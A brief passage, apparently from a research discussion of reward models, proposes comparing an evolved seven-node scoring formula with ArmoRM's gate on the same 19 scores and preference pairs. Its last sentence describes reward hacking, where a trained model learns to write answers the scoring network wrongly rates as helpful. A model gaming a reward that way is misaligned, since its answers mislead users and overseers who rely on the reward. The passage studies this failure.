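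A fair test would give the evolved formula and ArmoRM's gate the same 19 scores and the same preference pairs, so that they differed only in how they combined the scores. If the formula were nearly as accurate on new pairs, researchers could then train a language model on each reward and have people judge the answers as the rewards rise. Some failures would probably appear under both, because a model that learns to write answers the scoring network wrongly rates as helpful will earn a high reward whether a gate or a seven-node formula combines the scores.
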